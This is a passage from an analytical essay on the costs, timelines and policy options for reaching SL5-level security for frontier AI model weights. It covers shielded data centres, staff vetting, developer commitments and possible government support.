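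Extra building time is expensive in itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. At that rate, a three-month delay from shielding would cost about $125 million, or $1.25 billion for a one-gigawatt campus.

New chips also take years to develop. A manufacturer has to include security features before it sends a design to the factory, so a customer who asks for them once the chip is on sale has to wait for a later generation. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will exist in time. Buyers have limited influence because so few companies make these chips, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026).

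Vetting suppliers is slow because there are so many. The SL5 draft requires a developer to rank its components by importance, keep lists of approved manufacturers and pass its security rules down to subcontractors. The checks extend to fourth- and fifth-tier suppliers. If no supplier of a critical part is trustworthy enough, the developer may have to make the part itself. IAPS warns that AI data centres still depend on some components from China, and that an attacker could tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before installation. Thiergart said in 2025 that there was no time to move the whole supply chain to the United States, so other safeguards would have to compensate.

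At least two employees with the draft's highest clearance must be in each Red Zone at all times. Filling two posts around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or about ten employees at 35 hours each. A company with ten Red Zones would need about 100 such employees, not counting those who escort researchers, vendors and repair technicians. It would also have to rescreen each of them every 13 months. The jobs could be hard to fill because employees would have to accept custodian-specific rules and restrictions on their work after leaving.

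A private company can't run the same checks as a government, because it can check an applicant's answers only against sources it may lawfully use. Official clearances would be more thorough, but Thiergart considers the US process too slow for the industry. She also notes that AI companies employ many foreign nationals, some of whom may be irreplaceable in critical positions. The Task Force hasn't worked out how to screen foreign nationals to an equivalent standard.

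| Item | Published duration | Published cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shielded buildings | "Years" | None |
| Chips with new security features | "Years" | None |
| Vetted supply chain | "Years" | None |
| Private staff vetting | None, but Anthropic's top-secret facility clearance took 18 months | None |
| RAND's inference-only data centre | None | None |
| Full-scale national SL5 facilities | None | Tens of billions of dollars |
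| Switching SL5 on after preparation | Within six months (a goal) | None |

### An option that takes six months to use

The Task Force wants companies to finish the slow work in advance, so that a company could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology gives the goal as three to six months. The Task Force isn't asking companies to isolate their models now.

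In the meantime, a company could presumably use the shielded building and new chips for ordinary work. To activate SL5, it would then cut the outside connections, move the weights into enclaves and start enforcing the access rules. This makes preparation less wasteful, because most of the expensive equipment would earn money from the start. The vetted staff and the shielding might still turn out to be unnecessary.

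Six months is also only a target, and nobody has tested it. A company would have to move its research onto the sealed network while the research continued, and would probably discover missing tools and software only after cutting the connection. Rehearsals in the SL5 group's mock data centres would help.

The timing looks poor even if the target is realistic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027.

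Suppose such a system arrives in mid-2027. If a company finished its preparations at the start of 2028 and began activating SL5 immediately, the system would have gone without that protection for a year. If it finished at the end of 2029, the gap would be three years. The Institute for Security and Technology expects automated AI research to come before SL5 on the default path.

The forecast could be wrong. Its main evidence is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one company, and before the update, even the author with the earliest date put the chance of such a system before 2029 at only 50%. If SL5 is late, it could still protect the models that come after the first automated researcher, which should be more valuable than it is if automated research works.

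A smaller site could be ready sooner. Nevo recommends starting with pilot facilities that run models but don't train them. These could serve government clients while engineers tested the design, and could also be used in an emergency to secure a model that was found to be dangerous only after training. This approach fits RAND's inference data centres well, but it wouldn't give a developer anywhere to do its research.

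### What developers have promised

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. If both estimates are right, the companies have gained about one level in a year. The two remaining levels are much harder to reach.

Anthropic has published the most detailed plans. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Both depend on what a model is capable of:

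| Model capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommended security for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3, its current standard | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replaces the rare experts needed to develop new ones | At least ASL-3, applied to more uses | Roughly SL4 |
| Automates research in AI or other strategic fields | Security research projects and intensive internal monitoring | Roughly SL4 |

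ASL-3 is Anthropic's own label and doesn't correspond to RAND's SL3. When Anthropic introduced ASL-3 in 2025, it described the security measures as protecting model weights from non-state attackers.

Anthropic and the Task Force differ most in the last row of the table. Thiergart and colleagues treat automated AI research as the main reason for SL5, while Anthropic recommends SL4 for the same capability. Anthropic also says that even teams backed by top-tier states should be unlikely to steal the weights. On RAND's scale, SL4 is meant to stop those states' standard operations but not their top-priority ones, and a model that automates AI research would obviously be a top priority for them.

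Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that the company dropped this commitment without lowering its existing protections. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers determine the pace of development. It will commit to the stricter recommendations only where it can be confident that its competitors are following them too.

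Anthropic has nevertheless begun experimenting with isolation, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. In May 2026, it postponed the project by four and a half months to concentrate on general security, and said it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much air-gapped work would reduce productivity, but not the physical security to match, because it gave other work priority. It plans to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future", but doesn't say who would use them.

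Anthropic has also built an inference verification prototype that works on its production traffic, and it now signs all internal token traffic. The signatures have exposed one rare, harmless fault. This work is probably the most practical progress so far on serving a model under strict isolation, since most published tests of verification used much smaller models in a laboratory. Anthropic hasn't released measurements from either prototype or a date for SL5.

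Public commitments from the other two leading developers were weaker when Nevo reviewed them in 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI named no concrete security measures or benchmarks for models that made chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely. OpenAI has since described isolated training clusters, which shows that a company's security can be stricter than its public commitments.

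### What a company would give up

The most obvious cost is lost income, since a company can't sell a covered model to the public. The size of the loss depends on how much of the company's revenue comes from its best model, a figure AI companies don't normally publish. Suppose a company earns $40 billion a year, half of it from that model. Covering the model for six months would cost $10 billion in sales, minus whatever customers spent on a weaker model instead. Over a few years, the lost sales could exceed the cost of the buildings.

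Reliability would suffer too. The encryptors between SL5 sites have to block all traffic when they fail, and the Task Force hasn't yet worked out how to provide backups, so a broken device could cut an office off from the model. Security alarms could also interrupt work, because investigating one may mean stopping a training run. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the cost of idle chips makes it harder to decide to stop.

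Slower research may be the greatest drawback, because a company could lose its lead permanently. Suppose two companies work at the same speed and one is three months ahead. If the leader isolates itself and its research slows by 20%, its lead disappears in 15 months. If its research slows by half, the lead disappears in six months, and if it slows by 5%, the lead lasts five years. Because the size of the slowdown matters this much, Anthropic's productivity measurements would be very useful to other developers.

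Thiergart shares this concern, although she leads the effort to make SL5 possible. She called the loss of productivity from the extreme compartmentalisation used in secret government programmes "prohibitive" for AI companies. The draft's remote offices and looser rules for experimental code should avoid some of that loss, but nobody has shown that they are enough.

### Whether SL5 is worth the cost

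The case for acting early is that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while AI models advance in months (War on the Rocks, 2025). A company that waits for proof that it needs SL5 can't make up the lost time, however much it spends.

Critics have reasonable grounds for doubt, since RAND's own experts ranged from those who thought SL3 was enough to those who thought nothing would work. RAND found that the measures most harmful to productivity and company culture were also the most disputed. For example, some experts wanted to give no more than a few tens of people authorised access to the weights, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

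Paying for SL5 makes sense only to people who think that SL3 is insufficient and that stronger security would help. Suppose SL5 costs $30 billion more than SL3 and lowers the chance of a successful theft from 50% to 30%. It is then worth buying if a theft would do more than $150 billion of damage. Experts who think SL3 is sufficient and experts who think nothing works would both expect the extra spending to hardly reduce the risk, so both would advise against it.

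There is evidence against both extremes. IAPS notes that Chinese state hackers have stayed inside critical US networks for months or years without detection, so defences designed for criminals are unlikely to stop them. Foreign states also frequently breach high-security government systems, as the pessimists would expect. But those systems usually have many users and connections, whereas an inference-only site could have a single outgoing connection that is too slow to extract the weights. Even a defence that eventually fails can be useful if it forces a state to use one of its few top-priority operations on a single company. Thiergart is confident that companies can at least make attacks much more expensive.

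Another objection is that theft will matter less if foreign developers catch up anyway. Thiergart answers that sabotage would then matter more. When two countries are nearly level and AI is speeding up its own development, damaging a rival's models for even a few weeks might decide who stays ahead. This is a good reason to protect models from tampering, but a weaker reason for measures such as the output cap, which only protects against theft.

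This evidence supports preparing to isolate models more strongly than isolating them now. Specifying chip features, choosing sites and setting up staff vetting cost far less than withdrawing a model from sale, and they keep isolation possible later. RAND similarly advises organisations that have to climb several security levels in a few years to start the slow measures for the higher levels while still working on the lower ones.

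### What governments could contribute

Companies are unlikely to pay for all this themselves, because they would bear only part of the damage from a theft. In the example above, a company that expected to lose $50 billion from a theft would spend $30 billion and gain only $10 billion from the lower risk. Nevo adds that a company investing heavily in security falls behind if its competitors don't do the same.

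Governments also have things that companies can't buy. They could check a job applicant against intelligence records, let developers use encryption devices certified by the NSA, and warn them about planned attacks. Nevo's proposed sprint would have the White House coordinate this work over two to three years:

- **Vetting.** Federal agencies would develop faster screening for AI staff, perhaps with changes to employment law. The nuclear industry already provides a precedent.
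- **Hardware.** The government would share protections against tampering and stray signals that it has so far kept to itself, and pay for research on more secure chips.
- **Testing.** The NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every three months, using unknown software flaws, break-ins and insiders' passwords.
- **Buildings.** The Defense or Energy Department would run small pilots before helping to build full-scale sites.

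Thiergart suggested cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules as rewards for companies that reach a high security level. In the Carnegie Endowment's model, energy prices affect a data centre's returns much less than how soon it opens, which suggests that exemptions would be the better reward. A faster permit could offset the months that shielding adds.

Common rules would deal with the problem of competitors who don't isolate their models. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared four ways to improve security:

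| Approach | Who takes part | Expected security | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by law | All developers of high-risk models | High, including against states | High |
| Approval for sales to the federal government | Developers that want those sales | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Volunteers | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Volunteers | Low | Low |

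Only the first is likely to bring the industry close to SL5, because companies would join the others only if the requirements were modest. A US law still wouldn't bind developers in other countries, so American companies could reasonably worry about slowing down.

No government standard yet exists that a law could enforce. The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards with the needs of AI training centres and found that none was designed for such centres. Few of the standards recommend enough protection against stray signals, except at classified sites. The Foundation proposed adding AI-specific rules to an existing government catalogue, and the Task Force built its draft this way.

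The US standards agency NIST has started work on official guidance. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft released in July, covers threats to the computing environment, meaning how a data centre controls access, manages its machines and stores data. It leaves buildings, supply chains and staff to a later initiative, although these are among the items that take longest to prepare. Public comments closed on 25 September. The guidance is voluntary for companies, but it could be written into federal contracts, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's note to clients. NIST is at least in touch with the people working on SL5, since Thiergart presented the draft standard at its July workshop (NIST, 2026).

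Some proposals would give the government a permanent role. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommends designating AI data centres a critical infrastructure sector, with federal minimum standards for digital and physical security. Nevo wants the government to own the full-scale SL5 sites and run them in partnership with companies, as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories. That would solve much of the funding and vetting problem, but a developer might hesitate to keep its most valuable model in a government building, particularly after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.
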